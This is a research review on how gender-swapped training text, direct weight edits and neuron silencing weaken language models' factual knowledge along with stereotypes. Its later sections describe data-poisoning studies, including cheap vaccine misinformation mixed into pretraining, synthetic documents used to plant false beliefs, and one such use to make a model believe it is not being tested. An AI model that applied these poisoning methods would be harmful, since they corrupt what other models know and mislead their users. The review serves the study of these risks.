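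Xie and Lukasiewicz also trained models on text with racial terms swapped, but they ran LAMA only on the models trained on gender swaps. Their list for race includes the triples "africa, america, asia" and "africa, america, china", so a program using it could turn "Kenya is a country in Africa" into "Kenya is a country in China". Testing the models trained on racial swaps would have been more revealing, because LAMA is well suited to finding damage of that kind.

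### A model that learned from rewritten text from the start

The models described so far, or at least those whose training the researchers ran themselves, had learned from unswapped text first, but Qian and colleagues trained their FairBERTa model on altered text from the start. They altered RoBERTa's pretraining text with the same rewriting model that produced "King Victor", keeping the total amount of text the same. They made one version with 16 gigabytes of text and another with 160.

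Qian and colleagues compared FairBERTa with RoBERTa on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. With 16 gigabytes of training text, FairBERTa averaged 83.32 and RoBERTa 83.26. With 160 gigabytes, the averages were 84.65 and 84.29. The 16-gigabyte comparison is better controlled because Qian and colleagues trained both models themselves, while the larger RoBERTa was the version its developers had released.

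FairBERTa was also less biased than RoBERTa on most measures, but not all. HolisticBias tests whether a model assigns the same sentence a different likelihood depending on which group it describes. The share of gender comparisons with a significant difference fell from 36.1 to 19.9 percent with the smaller collection, but only from 40.6 to 35.7 percent with the larger one. On a test of age stereotypes, the smaller FairBERTa did considerably worse than RoBERTa.

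This is the best evidence that extensive rewriting need not harm a model's general command of language. It does not show whether rewriting harms factual knowledge, because Qian and colleagues did not test either model's recall of facts. A model that had learned about a King Victor instead of Queen Victoria could still recognise a positive film review.

Qian and colleagues also rewrote the training examples for the GLUE tasks. This lowered the smaller FairBERTa's score by about one point on average, and by 2.7 points on a task with few training examples. To measure fairness on these tasks, they rewrote the test questions too and counted how often a model's answer changed, with fewer changes giving a better score. This is sensible for judging a restaurant review, as the reviewer's name should make no difference. On medical questions, it would penalise a model for giving different answers about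 a pregnant woman and a pregnant man. Qian and colleagues expect rewriting to leave the correct answer unchanged on most of their chosen tasks, and warn against using the measure for hate speech, where the group mentioned can determine whether a statement counts as hateful.

### How a general test misses a narrow loss

Suppose 10 of a test's 1,000 questions depend on factual gender, and a model goes from answering all 10 correctly to answering only 5 correctly. Its total score falls by half a percentage point. If the test had no such questions, the score wouldn't fall at all. Qian and colleagues found differences of up to 3 points, in both directions, between FairBERTa and RoBERTa on single GLUE tasks, so a half-point drop would pass unnoticed.

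The format of the tests also hides losses. In most GLUE tasks, the passage supplies whatever the model needs. If a passage says that the queen gave her speech on Tuesday, a model can work out when she spoke without knowing that queens are women. GLUE also involves fine-tuning on labelled examples before each test, which may restore some of what a model has lost or damage the model further.

The BERT model of Chen and colleagues shows both problems. Its general language score on StereoSet, which records how often it prefers a relevant word to an unrelated one, fell only from 84.17 to 83.08 after CDA, while a quarter of its answers about gender changed. Its GLUE average fell much further, from 79.24 to 62.77. But the model with dropout training also fell, to 63.50, and the two had identical scores on four of the nine tasks, as would happen if both had failed during fine-tuning and gave the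 same answer to every question. The drop therefore provides no evidence about the effect of swapped text, although the GLUE average alone would suggest that CDA had badly damaged the model.

Narrow tests such as DiFair and BiaScope have the opposite weakness. They deliberately collect sentences in which a group difference matters, so their figures don't measure how often a user of such a model would run into an error. In most ordinary text, several words indicate the gender, and pronouns, the cue that survived best, are among the most common.

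### Difference awareness in newer models

Since 2025, researchers have studied a related problem in much more capable models. Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to distinguish between groups when there is good reason to. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups identically. A model that had lost all its factual knowledge about gender could get a perfect score on many of these tests.

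They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it does not. Four sets are about facts, such as which of two countries has a higher percentage of Christians, or whether a synagogue may consider only Reform Jews for the post of executive director. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Two scores summarise the answers:

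difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where the groups differ, A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the wrong group, and C "no difference". For questions where they don't differ, D and E are the number of times it picks one group or the other. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 on the first measure, while random guessing would score a third. The second measure falls when the model picks a group even though there is no difference. A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones would score 75 percent on it.

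Wang and colleagues studied ten models and found that common ways of reducing bias can backfire. For instance, asking a model to remove bias from its answer could make it less willing to acknowledge a real difference, even on factual questions. They also mention that Claude said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. These failures resemble those expected from training on gender-swapped text, but the similarity is no evidence of a common cause. The interventions they describe act on finished models, and a model can learn to play down group differences from instructions or later training without seeing swapped text.

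*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) suggests that models may still have the knowledge. It proposes that they fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut, because it is hard to decide whether a difference matters and answer the question in one step. In its tests, ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, first decided whether the situation called for equal or different treatment and only then answered. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even against a method that showed the models worked examples from the same set. However, the tests used only the questions about values and left out the factual ones, because a wrong answer to a factual question could come from missing knowledge, which is what one would want to measure after training on swapped text.

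Neither study trains a model on swapped text, and no published experiment appears to have repeated the DiFair or BiaScope comparison on a current model. *Rewriting History* did pretrain models on swapped text but did not test their factual knowledge. DiFair offers weak evidence that larger models are less affected. BERT-large lost 32 percent of its gender-specific score after CDA, compared with 41 percent for BERT-base, but different teams had trained the two CDA versions. Larger models also learn more from rare sentences, which could help them retain the true version of a fact or make them learn the false one faster.

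## Changing a model's weights directly

In the DiFair tests, training on gender-swapped text weakened models' knowledge of factual gender along with their stereotypes. One reason is that swapping changes the word counts for both. A model may also store both in the same weights, in which case even a rewrite that altered only the stereotyped sentences could damage facts. Researchers can test this without editing any text, by changing a trained model's weights to remove a stereotype and then checking whether the model still gets facts right.

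### How learning one sentence affects another

Each training step adjusts the weights to make the current sentence more likely, and the same weights help determine the probability of every other sentence. Let g be a sentence's gradient, the list of numbers that gives how fast its penalty rises as each weight increases. After a small training step of size η on sentence A, the penalty for another sentence B changes by about

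change in penalty for B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Learning A makes B more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. Training on "The nurse said he was tired" would therefore make "The queen said she was tired" less likely if the two sentences push the same weights in opposite directions.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that the cosine similarity between the gradients of two related facts strongly indicates whether a change to one will spread to the other. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) instead compares the model's internal representations of two facts, which is faster because it needs only part of one pass through the model.

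Still, editing a finished model differs from training on altered text. An edit makes a large change to a few chosen weights, while training makes many tiny changes to all of them. Ordinary training text also contains many true sentences about queens, which would repair some of the damage, while nothing counteracts an edit. A model trained on rewritten text from the start might also store stereotypes and facts in different places. The results below therefore apply more closely to fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model, than to pretraining.

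### Neurons that serve both stereotype and fact

Veloso and Schütze searched two models that are small by 2026 standards, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, for the parts that produce gendered answers. They used some prompts that depend on factual gender, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", and others that depend on a stereotype, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't".

They first looked for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that can perform a task without the rest. They paired each prompt with a counterpart of the opposite gender, such as "The man is nice, isn't", and estimated how much the answer would change if a single connection carried the counterpart's signal. They then ranked the connections by this score and kept the smallest set that recovered at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They tried set sizes in steps of 10,000 connections, less than 1 percent of the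 total.

The circuits for stereotypes and facts overlapped heavily and could largely perform each other's tasks. For example, the Llama circuit for stating the gender of a stereotyped person recovered all of the model's performance on prompts like "She identifies as". On average, circuits for stating a gender recovered slightly more performance on prompts that ask for a gender (77 percent) than on prompts that ask for a pronoun (73 percent).

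Some of this overlap may come from the method. The search compares a stereotyped word, such as "nurse", with a word that has factual gender, such as "man". Connections that carry the meaning of "man" will therefore score highly and end up in the circuit for the stereotype. Comparing "nurse" with "mechanic" would have avoided this. It would also help to know how well a circuit for an unrelated task does on these prompts.

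The second search looks for individual neurons and needs no counterpart. A neuron is a unit whose output is a single number. The method raises that number from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and records how strongly the probability of the expected answer responds at each step. The neuron's score is its normal value multiplied by the average response. Veloso and Schütze picked the neurons that scored highest on stereotyped prompts such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:", and set their outputs to zero. The table gives the results for Llama.

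| Prompts | Neurons silenced | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0 | 67.66% | 28.90% | 3.43% |
| | 50 | 47.03% | 23.81% | 29.16% |
| Factual | 0 | 91.49% | 7.17% | 1.33% |
| | 50 | 79.86% | 12.38% | 7.77% |

The expected answer to the stereotyped prompts lost more than 20 points, but the correct answer to the factual prompts also lost almost 12. A bias test made up only of stereotyped prompts would miss the second loss, and the change would look like a success. The result looks even worse when the two genders are compared. On stereotyped prompts, the expected gender went from 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one to 2.0 times, while on factual prompts the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. The stereotyped answers gave way mostly to neutral ones such as "they", while the model's knowledge of which gender is right became much weaker.

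The published percentages imply a total of 182 factual prompts. Llama preferred the right gender on all of them before the change. Afterwards it preferred the wrong gender on 10 and the neutral answer on 9, so on about one prompt in ten the change altered its preferred answer and didn't just lower its confidence.

Llama also became less likely to give any gendered answer. Each row of the table adds up to 100 percent, so the figures are shares among three answers and leave out all other words. In ordinary probability, the gap between the male and female answers on the factual prompts fell from 43.8 to 18.0 points, a much steeper drop than the shares suggest, so a good deal of probability must have gone to other words. Olmo also shifted away from gendered words. Veloso and Schütze listed its ten likeliest next words for each stereotyped pronoun prompt, before and after silencing only five neurons.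 The number of personal pronouns in the lists fell from 308 to 130, while the number of verbs in their base form, which rarely fit after a prompt like "The nurse laughed because", rose from 232 to 344.

Two controls help to interpret the result. Silencing 50 random neurons in Llama changed almost nothing, so the loss is not what any small injury would cause. The researchers also silenced 50 neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped prompts but not for factual ones. This moved both scores by only 0.3 points, and upwards. The neurons that matter for the stereotype are therefore largely ones that the facts need as well. (Removing shared neurons from the list also removes many of the most influential ones, which may account for part of the difference.)

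The damage depends on the model and on how the neurons are silenced. When Veloso and Schütze tried to remove a stereotype by setting 50 neurons to their average output instead of zero, Llama lost 6 points on stereotyped prompts and 3 on factual ones. Olmo lost 14 points on stereotyped prompts and 33 on factual ones, more than twice as many.

### Removing the stereotype and protecting the fact

Silencing a neuron that contributes to both stereotypes and factual gender associations can weaken both. Limisiewicz and colleagues instead worked with directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Their method, 2DAMA, changes a model's weights to try to remove the directions that carry stereotypes and keep those that carry factual gender.

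The researchers fed the model sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 occupations, and recorded the activity at certain layers. They did the same with 13 pairs of words that have a factual gender, such as "king" and "queen". This gave them two signals, one for stereotypes and one for facts. To erase the stereotype signal, they looked for the matrix P that solves this problem:

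minimise E‖PX − X‖², subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

Here X is the layer's output and Z is the stereotype signal. The solution is the smallest change to the output that removes every linear relationship with the stereotype signal. 2DAMA relaxes this requirement by keeping any direction whose link to stereotypes is very weak compared with its link to factual gender. The researchers then built the result into the layer's weights.

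Limisiewicz and colleagues proved that erasing the stereotype signal would leave the factual gender signal intact if the two lay in perpendicular directions and were otherwise independent. They called these conditions unlikely in a real model, and their measurements support this. In 12 layers of Llama 2 13B, the method removed about 99 percent of the stereotype signal but also between 54 and 69 percent of the factual one.

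However, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread thinly over hundreds. 2DAMA kept between 12 and 22 directions in each layer and removed between 304 and 782. This is more hopeful than the neuron results, because signals that share neurons can still differ in direction.

To see how the edit affected the model's answers, the researchers tested it on other occupation words and fitted a straight-line formula:

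P(he) − P(she) = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

People rated each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotype (x_s) and once for factual gender (x_f). The coefficients a_s and a_f measure how much each rating affects the model's choice of pronoun. The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how much of each effect remained, with and without the rule that protects factual directions.

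| Model | Stereotype, no protection | Stereotype, 2DAMA | Fact, no protection | Fact, 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 53% | 47% | 63% |

Facts survived better than stereotypes in every case, so the edit did separate them to some extent. But even with protection, all three models lost more than a third of the influence of factual gender. Protection also restored some of the stereotype's influence: 9 points in Llama 2 13B, where it preserved 15 points of factual influence, and 21 points in Llama 3, where it preserved 16.

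Hardly any of this showed up on general tests. Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 72.6 to 71.2 percent on one part of a school science test and from 46.8 to 46.1 percent on the other.

Losing factual gender information can itself make a model unfair. Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R, a translation model, and had it translate English sentences into Czech, which marks the gender of most occupations. Before the edit, the model's score for using the right form was 2.1 points higher for men than for women. Erasing stereotypes without protecting factual gender information widened this gap to 17.7 points, while the most protective setting limited it to 7.2. This is probably because a model that is worse at using clues to gender defaults to the masculine form more often.

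### How a knowledge edit works

The methods described so far act on gender as a whole, whereas a knowledge edit is meant to change one fact or association. Editing usually involves finding where the model stores that fact or association, changing the weights there and checking the result.

Chen and colleagues locate associations in a model, such as the one between "Mom" and taking care of the child. They run the model on the sentence about Mom and save its internal activity at every layer. They then replace "Mom" with "Dad", which lowers the probability of the stereotyped ending. Finally, they run the "Dad" sentence again, but restore the activity saved from the "Mom" sentence at one layer. Suppose the ending has a probability of 70 percent with "Mom" and 40 percent with "Dad", and restoring a certain layer brings it back to 60 percent. That layer accounts for 20 of the 30 points. They intervene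 at the layer with the largest effect, which in BERT is the last.

ROME, a widely used editing method, then changes the weights of one layer. If the layer multiplies its input k by a matrix W, ROME replaces W with W + abᵀ. The vector b picks out the internal pattern for the subject of the fact, and a is the change in output that makes the new answer likely. For any input, the layer now computes

(W + abᵀ)k = Wk + a(b · k)

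If an input has nothing in common with b, the last term is zero and the output stays the same. If the input partly overlaps with b, the edit pushes its output towards the new answer too. An edit can therefore alter facts about other people or things that the model represents in a similar way.

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. MEND trains a small second network to turn a gradient into an edit. FAST, which Chen and colleagues developed to remove stereotypes, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network beside the chosen layer.

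Researchers usually check whether an edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its unrelated answers stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that these checks are not enough, because changing one fact implies changes to others, which they call ripple effects.

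### One edit and its consequences

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* illustrates the problem with an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. If the model absorbed this as a coherent fact, it would answer as follows:

| Question after the edit | Right answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| What is DiCaprio's citizenship? | Syria | The edit itself |
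| What is Leonardo Wilhelm DiCaprio's citizenship? | Syria | Another name for the same person |
| What is the capital of the country DiCaprio is a citizen of? | Damascus | The edit combined with a fact about Syria |
| What is the citizenship of the male lead in *Titanic*? | Syria | The edit reached through another fact |
| Where was DiCaprio born? | Los Angeles | A fact about him that should stay the same |
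| What is DiCaprio's native language? | English | A fact about him that should stay the same |
| What is Kate Winslet's citizenship? | United Kingdom | A fact about somebody else |

Cohen and colleagues built a test of several thousand edits, with questions like most of these. They scored only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, methods that change weights averaged between 38 and 66 percent correct across models.

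Accuracy was at least 87 percent on questions that used other names. Questions like the ones about the capital and *Titanic* were much harder. In GPT-2, ROME and MEMIT got 35 to 39 percent of them right, and MEND got 14 to 17 percent. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that accuracy keeps falling as questions require more steps of reasoning.

The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. In GPT-2, the three methods preserved only 34 to 39 percent of the tested facts about the edited person or thing, so the model could easily get DiCaprio's birthplace wrong after an edit. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* describes one way this happens, in which the model learns the new answer too well and gives "Syria" even when asked about language.

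Cohen and colleagues read 200 failed answers from an early LLaMA model edited with ROME and found that most were new errors or evasions. The model gave its old answer in 20.5 percent of them, avoided the question with words such as "unknown" in 45 percent, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5 percent.

Larger models handled ripple effects better, but facts that an edit logically implied were harder to get right when the subject was famous. GPT-J edited with ROME correctly answered 53.8 percent of questions about such facts for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5 percent for popular ones. More facts depend on a famous person's details, so there is more to update.

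The researchers also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. For LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model could apparently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so the problem was how ROME had stored it. An edited model may therefore call DiCaprio Syrian but still name Washington as his country's capital. This test did not cover false statements learned from many training sentences, which might spread more consistently because the sentences could include some of the consequences.

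Newer methods are designed to control both kinds of error together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes one that lists which facts should change and which should stay the same, optimises for both, and skips edits that look risky. It reports better results on both, but states that a finite list cannot guarantee the right outcome for facts outside it.

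### Side effects on other people

An edit to facts about one person can also damage a model's facts about other people. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) collected 3,516 edits to biographical facts and tested whether this damage was worse for some groups. For example, when an edit changed a mathematician's native language from Dutch to English, they tested whether it lowered the model's confidence that Barack Obama's native language is English.

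Changing one fact often weakened others, and some groups were affected more than others. After MEND changed a random person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black citizens of African countries and East Asian citizens of Asian countries. Its confidence fell less for citizens of North American countries, whatever their race. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on more text about North America and so had stored those facts more firmly. Rewriting training text may well have a similar effect on facts about people who seldom appear in it.

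They also edited people's gender, for example by making the physicist Lee DuBridge a woman, and then asked about the person's field of work. Edits to gender, birthplace or citizenship particularly damaged knowledge of such unrelated details. Training on a gender-swapped biography should do less harm, because the text would still say that DuBridge was a physicist and the model would keep learning that, whereas a direct edit doesn't restate his profession.

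### Using edits to remove stereotypes

Edits look much safer in the BiaScope test of Chen and colleagues, which measures how many answers about real group differences a model keeps. BERT kept 75 percent of these answers after training on gender-swapped text and more than 93 percent after edits, but two of the three methods removed hardly any bias. The table compares retention with the StereoSet stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal. The fourth column, calculated from the scores, shows how much of the excess over 50 each method removed.

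| Model and type of bias | Method | Stereotype score, before and after | Excess removed | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | ROME | 60.28 → 60.02 | 3% | 97.22% |
| | MEMIT | 60.28 → 59.64 | 6% | 93.75% |
| | FAST | 60.28 → 51.16 | 89% | 95.83% |
| BERT, race | ROME | 57.03 → 56.39 | 9% | 87.75% |
| | MEMIT | 57.03 → 56.21 | 12% | 80.33% |
| | FAST | 57.03 → 51.93 | 73% | 89.58% |
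| GPT-2, gender | FAST | 62.65 → 54.91 | 61% | 82.14% |
| Llama-2-7B | FAST | 66.28 → 55.70 | 65% | 78.57% |

ROME's high retention on gender is weak evidence in its favour, since a method that did nothing would retain 100 percent. FAST removed most of the measured bias in BERT and kept nearly all the answers, which is the best evidence that a stereotype can be weakened without much harm to related facts. However, the test had only about 48 gender statements, so the difference in retention between FAST and ROME amounts to less than one answer. FAST also did worse on GPT-2 and Llama-2, where about a fifth of the answers changed.

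FAST achieves its result because its training explicitly penalizes changes to other predictions. The training narrows the gap between a stereotyped statement and its counterpart, while two penalty terms keep the model's other predictions close to the original. When Chen and colleagues removed the main penalty term, retention fell from 95.83 to 43.75 percent and the model's general language score fell from 86.3 to 58.5. Training on rewritten text normally includes no such penalty. The choice of layer also affected the results. Intervening in BERT's middle layers reduced bias but also lost many answers, which suggests that stereotypes and facts are harder to separate there.

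Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, combined a similar penalty with small networks that generate the weight changes. Their method lowered Llama 3 8B's gender stereotype score from 72.25 to 49.18, close to the ideal of 50. But the model's general language score on StereoSet fell from 95.8 to 82.4 percent. It now rated nonsense, such as girls being more "fish" than boys, as more likely than a meaningful sentence about one time in six, up from one in 24. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70 to 65.2 percent. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on general abilities as small, which is truer of the other three models they tested than of Llama 3. They did not test whether the models kept their factual knowledge about gender.

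### Single edits and reworded sentences

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested seven methods on Llama-2-7B. They used 929 pairs of sentences in which the model gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and tried to reverse that preference one pair at a time. The table shows some of the results. One of the methods, SERAC, leaves the weights unchanged and keeps its edits in a separate memory.

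| Method | Preference reversed | Unrelated answers unchanged | Reworded sentences also reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.8% | 97.4% | 5.0% |
| MEMIT | 94.2% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| MEND | 91.7% | 96.7% | 6.2% |
| SERAC | 99.3% | 99.6% | 2.8% |

Five of the seven methods left more than 97 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. Yan and colleagues conclude that editing can remove a bias without hurting the model's knowledge. But the test used unrelated prompts from a general collection of facts, so an edit that weakened the link between "nurse" and "women" could also damage the link between "queen" and "she" without affecting the score.

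The last column suggests that the edits barely carried over to other wordings. If so, they changed the probability of a particular sentence more than they changed the stereotype. The test is strict, though, because a model passed only if all three rewordings of the less biased sentence were more probable than all three rewordings of the biased one. If the six sentences were ranked at random, this would happen one time in 20, so a model with no preference would score about 5 percent. The low scores show that the edits did not create a firm new preference, but they don't show how much of the old one survived.

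### What happens after many edits

Each edit removes one biased sentence, so a developer would need to make many. Yan and colleagues applied all 929 edits in sequence. With ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged dropped sharply after more than 32 edits. Ordinary fine-tuning, one sentence at a time, altered some of these answers after a single edit and left 1.4 percent of them unchanged by the end. SERAC and a very cautious form of fine-tuning performed best. For most methods, later edits also undid earlier ones, reducing the success rate on already edited sentences to about 40 percent.

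| Llama-2-7B | CrowS-Pairs (bias) | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 66.9 | 31.4 | 69.1 | 39.0 |
| After ROME | 47.5 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| After MEMIT | 42.1 | 14.9 | 50.8 | 48.6 |
| After cautious fine-tuning | 64.8 | 31.3 | 68.6 | 39.1 |

ROME's bias score of 47.5 is close to the ideal of 50, but this may reflect damage to the model rather than less bias. A model that can no longer tell sentences apart would also choose the stereotyped one about half the time, and ROME's WinoGrande score of 50.1 is about what guessing between two choices would produce. Yan and colleagues suggest that the higher TruthfulQA scores mean that removing stereotypes made the model more truthful. General damage is a likelier explanation, because the same models had lost most of their ability on the other two tests. The cautious fine-tuning preserved those abilities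 but removed hardly any bias.

Gu and colleagues reported similar losses in a 2024 paper, *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*. Xu and colleagues cite it as one reason for testing their own method on general tasks.

More precise targets reduced the damage somewhat. In one version, Yan and colleagues trained only on the informative words that differed between the two sentences, instead of on everything after the subject. With ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the final success rate from 40 to 71 percent. It also raised the share of unrelated answers left unchanged, but only from 1.4 to 8.9 percent.

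## Training models on deliberately altered facts

In the experiments on gender-swapped text, nobody knew how many false statements a model had trained on. Researchers who write the false text themselves control how much of it a model trains on, so they can find out how much is needed to change the model's answers. They can also test whether the model only repeats a falsehood or reasons from it, and whether its other knowledge becomes less accurate.

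### Medical misinformation in pretraining text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and scientific papers, after replacing a small share of it with false medical articles. They prompted GPT-3.5 to write the articles in the style of a convincing research paper and include subtle falsehoods, such as a claim that an operation does not help the patients who normally have it. The articles averaged 600 tokens (words or pieces of words).

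In one set of experiments, Alber and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5 or 1 percent came from the false articles. They also replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost five dollars to generate. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that this increased harmful content by 4.8 percent.

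To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue openings such as "side effects of", followed by the name of a vaccine, and reviewed hundreds of the results by hand. They varied the names and the openings, so the increase in false statements probably reflects more than memorised sentences. But they did not challenge the models' claims or ask about their consequences, so the results don't show whether the tiny amount of altered text created a false belief. A model can write a falsehood slightly more often while still treating the truth as more likely.

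The figure of 0.001 percent also understates how concentrated the false text was. What a model learns about vaccines probably depends on the share of vaccine texts that are false, which was much higher. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that the names of specific drugs were among the rarest, so two thousand false articles about an obscure drug could well outnumber the true ones.

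Alber and colleagues report that the corrupted models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. The benchmarks include questions from licensing exams, which cover all of medicine, so errors about vaccines would hardly affect the score.

### Thousands of documents that agree on one falsehood

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a finished model on documents written by another model, all of which treat the same false statement as true. Safety researchers use this method, for example, to make a model believe that nobody is testing it. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) describes frequent use of the method.

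*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe false statements they are trained on. For each statement, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, including background and consequences. In one world, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in each world, such as news articles and textbook passages, averaging about 500 tokens. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They did this separately for 24 false statements, ranging from plausible recent events to a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

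To test whether the cake model could use what it had learned rather than only repeat it, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They also challenged the models on the false statements. In one test they told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and in another a second model argued against the false statement over four turns. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish true from false statements by a model's internal activity, and applied it to the planted statements.

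Most of the planted statements passed the tests. The models used them in their work and defended them in argument, and the classifier usually labelled the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Two other methods had more trouble with the tests. When the researchers put the falsehood in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model acted on it but often abandoned it under pressure. AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing a model's knowledge, performed poorly on nearly every test.

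Training on blatant falsehoods changed models' answers less consistently. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model and trained classifiers specifically to separate true from false. The classifiers identified most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. They may have identified some falsehoods by the style of the synthetic documents, which used words like "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do.

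#### The dose and the documents

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to favour the falsehood between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible falsehoods was already high, while belief in blatant ones kept rising with more text. The probability the original model assigned to a false statement predicted fairly well how deeply the trained model would believe it.

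The researchers also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the amount of training fixed. For plausible statements, a smaller set repeated many times worked about as well. For one blatant falsehood, cutting the set from 40,000 to 2,000 documents lowered the rate of belief from 80 to 50 percent.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, contradicted the description in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Revising them to agree with the description, or to state it more directly, produced much stronger beliefs in the model, while making them more realistic helped far less.

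Models trained on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the falsehood to related problems. Repeating one altered sentence may therefore teach a model a wrong answer without changing much of its related knowledge.

### Effects beyond the planted statement

Training a model on so much text about one subject can make it bring up that subject where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval in the United States. When they asked the model for advice about a career in healthcare policy, it brought up Relyvrio. This happened less often when they added ordinary web pages to the training text, or when they started each synthetic document with a meaningless tag that the model was not trained to predict.

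Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training on false statements also damaged knowledge less closely related to them. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false statement. They then tested whether the models could still tell real things from fictional ones, using 24 real names, well-known fictional names such as Hogwarts, and newly invented names such as the Ondari River. The score was the average probability of the answer "real" for real things minus the average for fictional ones. The models lost much of the original model's ability to separate the two, although their results on general tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed no more than chance would explain.

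Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's internal activity as it processed a false statement. The models still represented false statements as false, except for the ones they had been trained on.

A comparison model trained on documents about 1,025 different false statements. Each document followed a tag containing its false statement, and the training also included documents about true facts and ordinary questions. This model kept most of its ability to tell real from fictional. The loss in the other models may therefore have come as much from concentrating the training on one subject as from the falsehood. Training a model on 10,000 documents about a single true fact would help separate the two explanations.

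A label saying only that a text has been rewritten may do little to stop the text from corrupting a model's knowledge. Such a label resembles the meaningless tag that Slocum and colleagues used, which did not prevent their models from believing the planted statements in ordinary conversation. In a preliminary test by Sutradhar and Roger, models trained at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) accepted a falsehood only when a tag was present, but at two higher rates they accepted it without the tag as well. Even the low-rate result may not apply to a label that only marks text as rewritten, because Sutradhar and Roger's tag contained the falsehood itself, so a model could read it there without having to store it.

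### Incorrect documents about a hazardous subject

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to prevent them from learning about a hazardous area of biology. Training on false documents did not achieve this, but filtering out text on the subject worked well. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the subject over 10,000 further training steps, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

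O'Brien and colleagues expected false information to strengthen this effect. They had a language model rewrite 24,453 documents on the subject in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice. The other changed the text radically and filled it with school-level biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the final stage of pretraining, which covered 50 billion tokens.

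The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the subject later, but O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on false documents often raised their scores on a multiple-choice test of the subject. The researchers suggest that the documents familiarised the models with biological terms, which helped them guess. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately, without a common plan, failed to give the models a coherent set of false beliefs.

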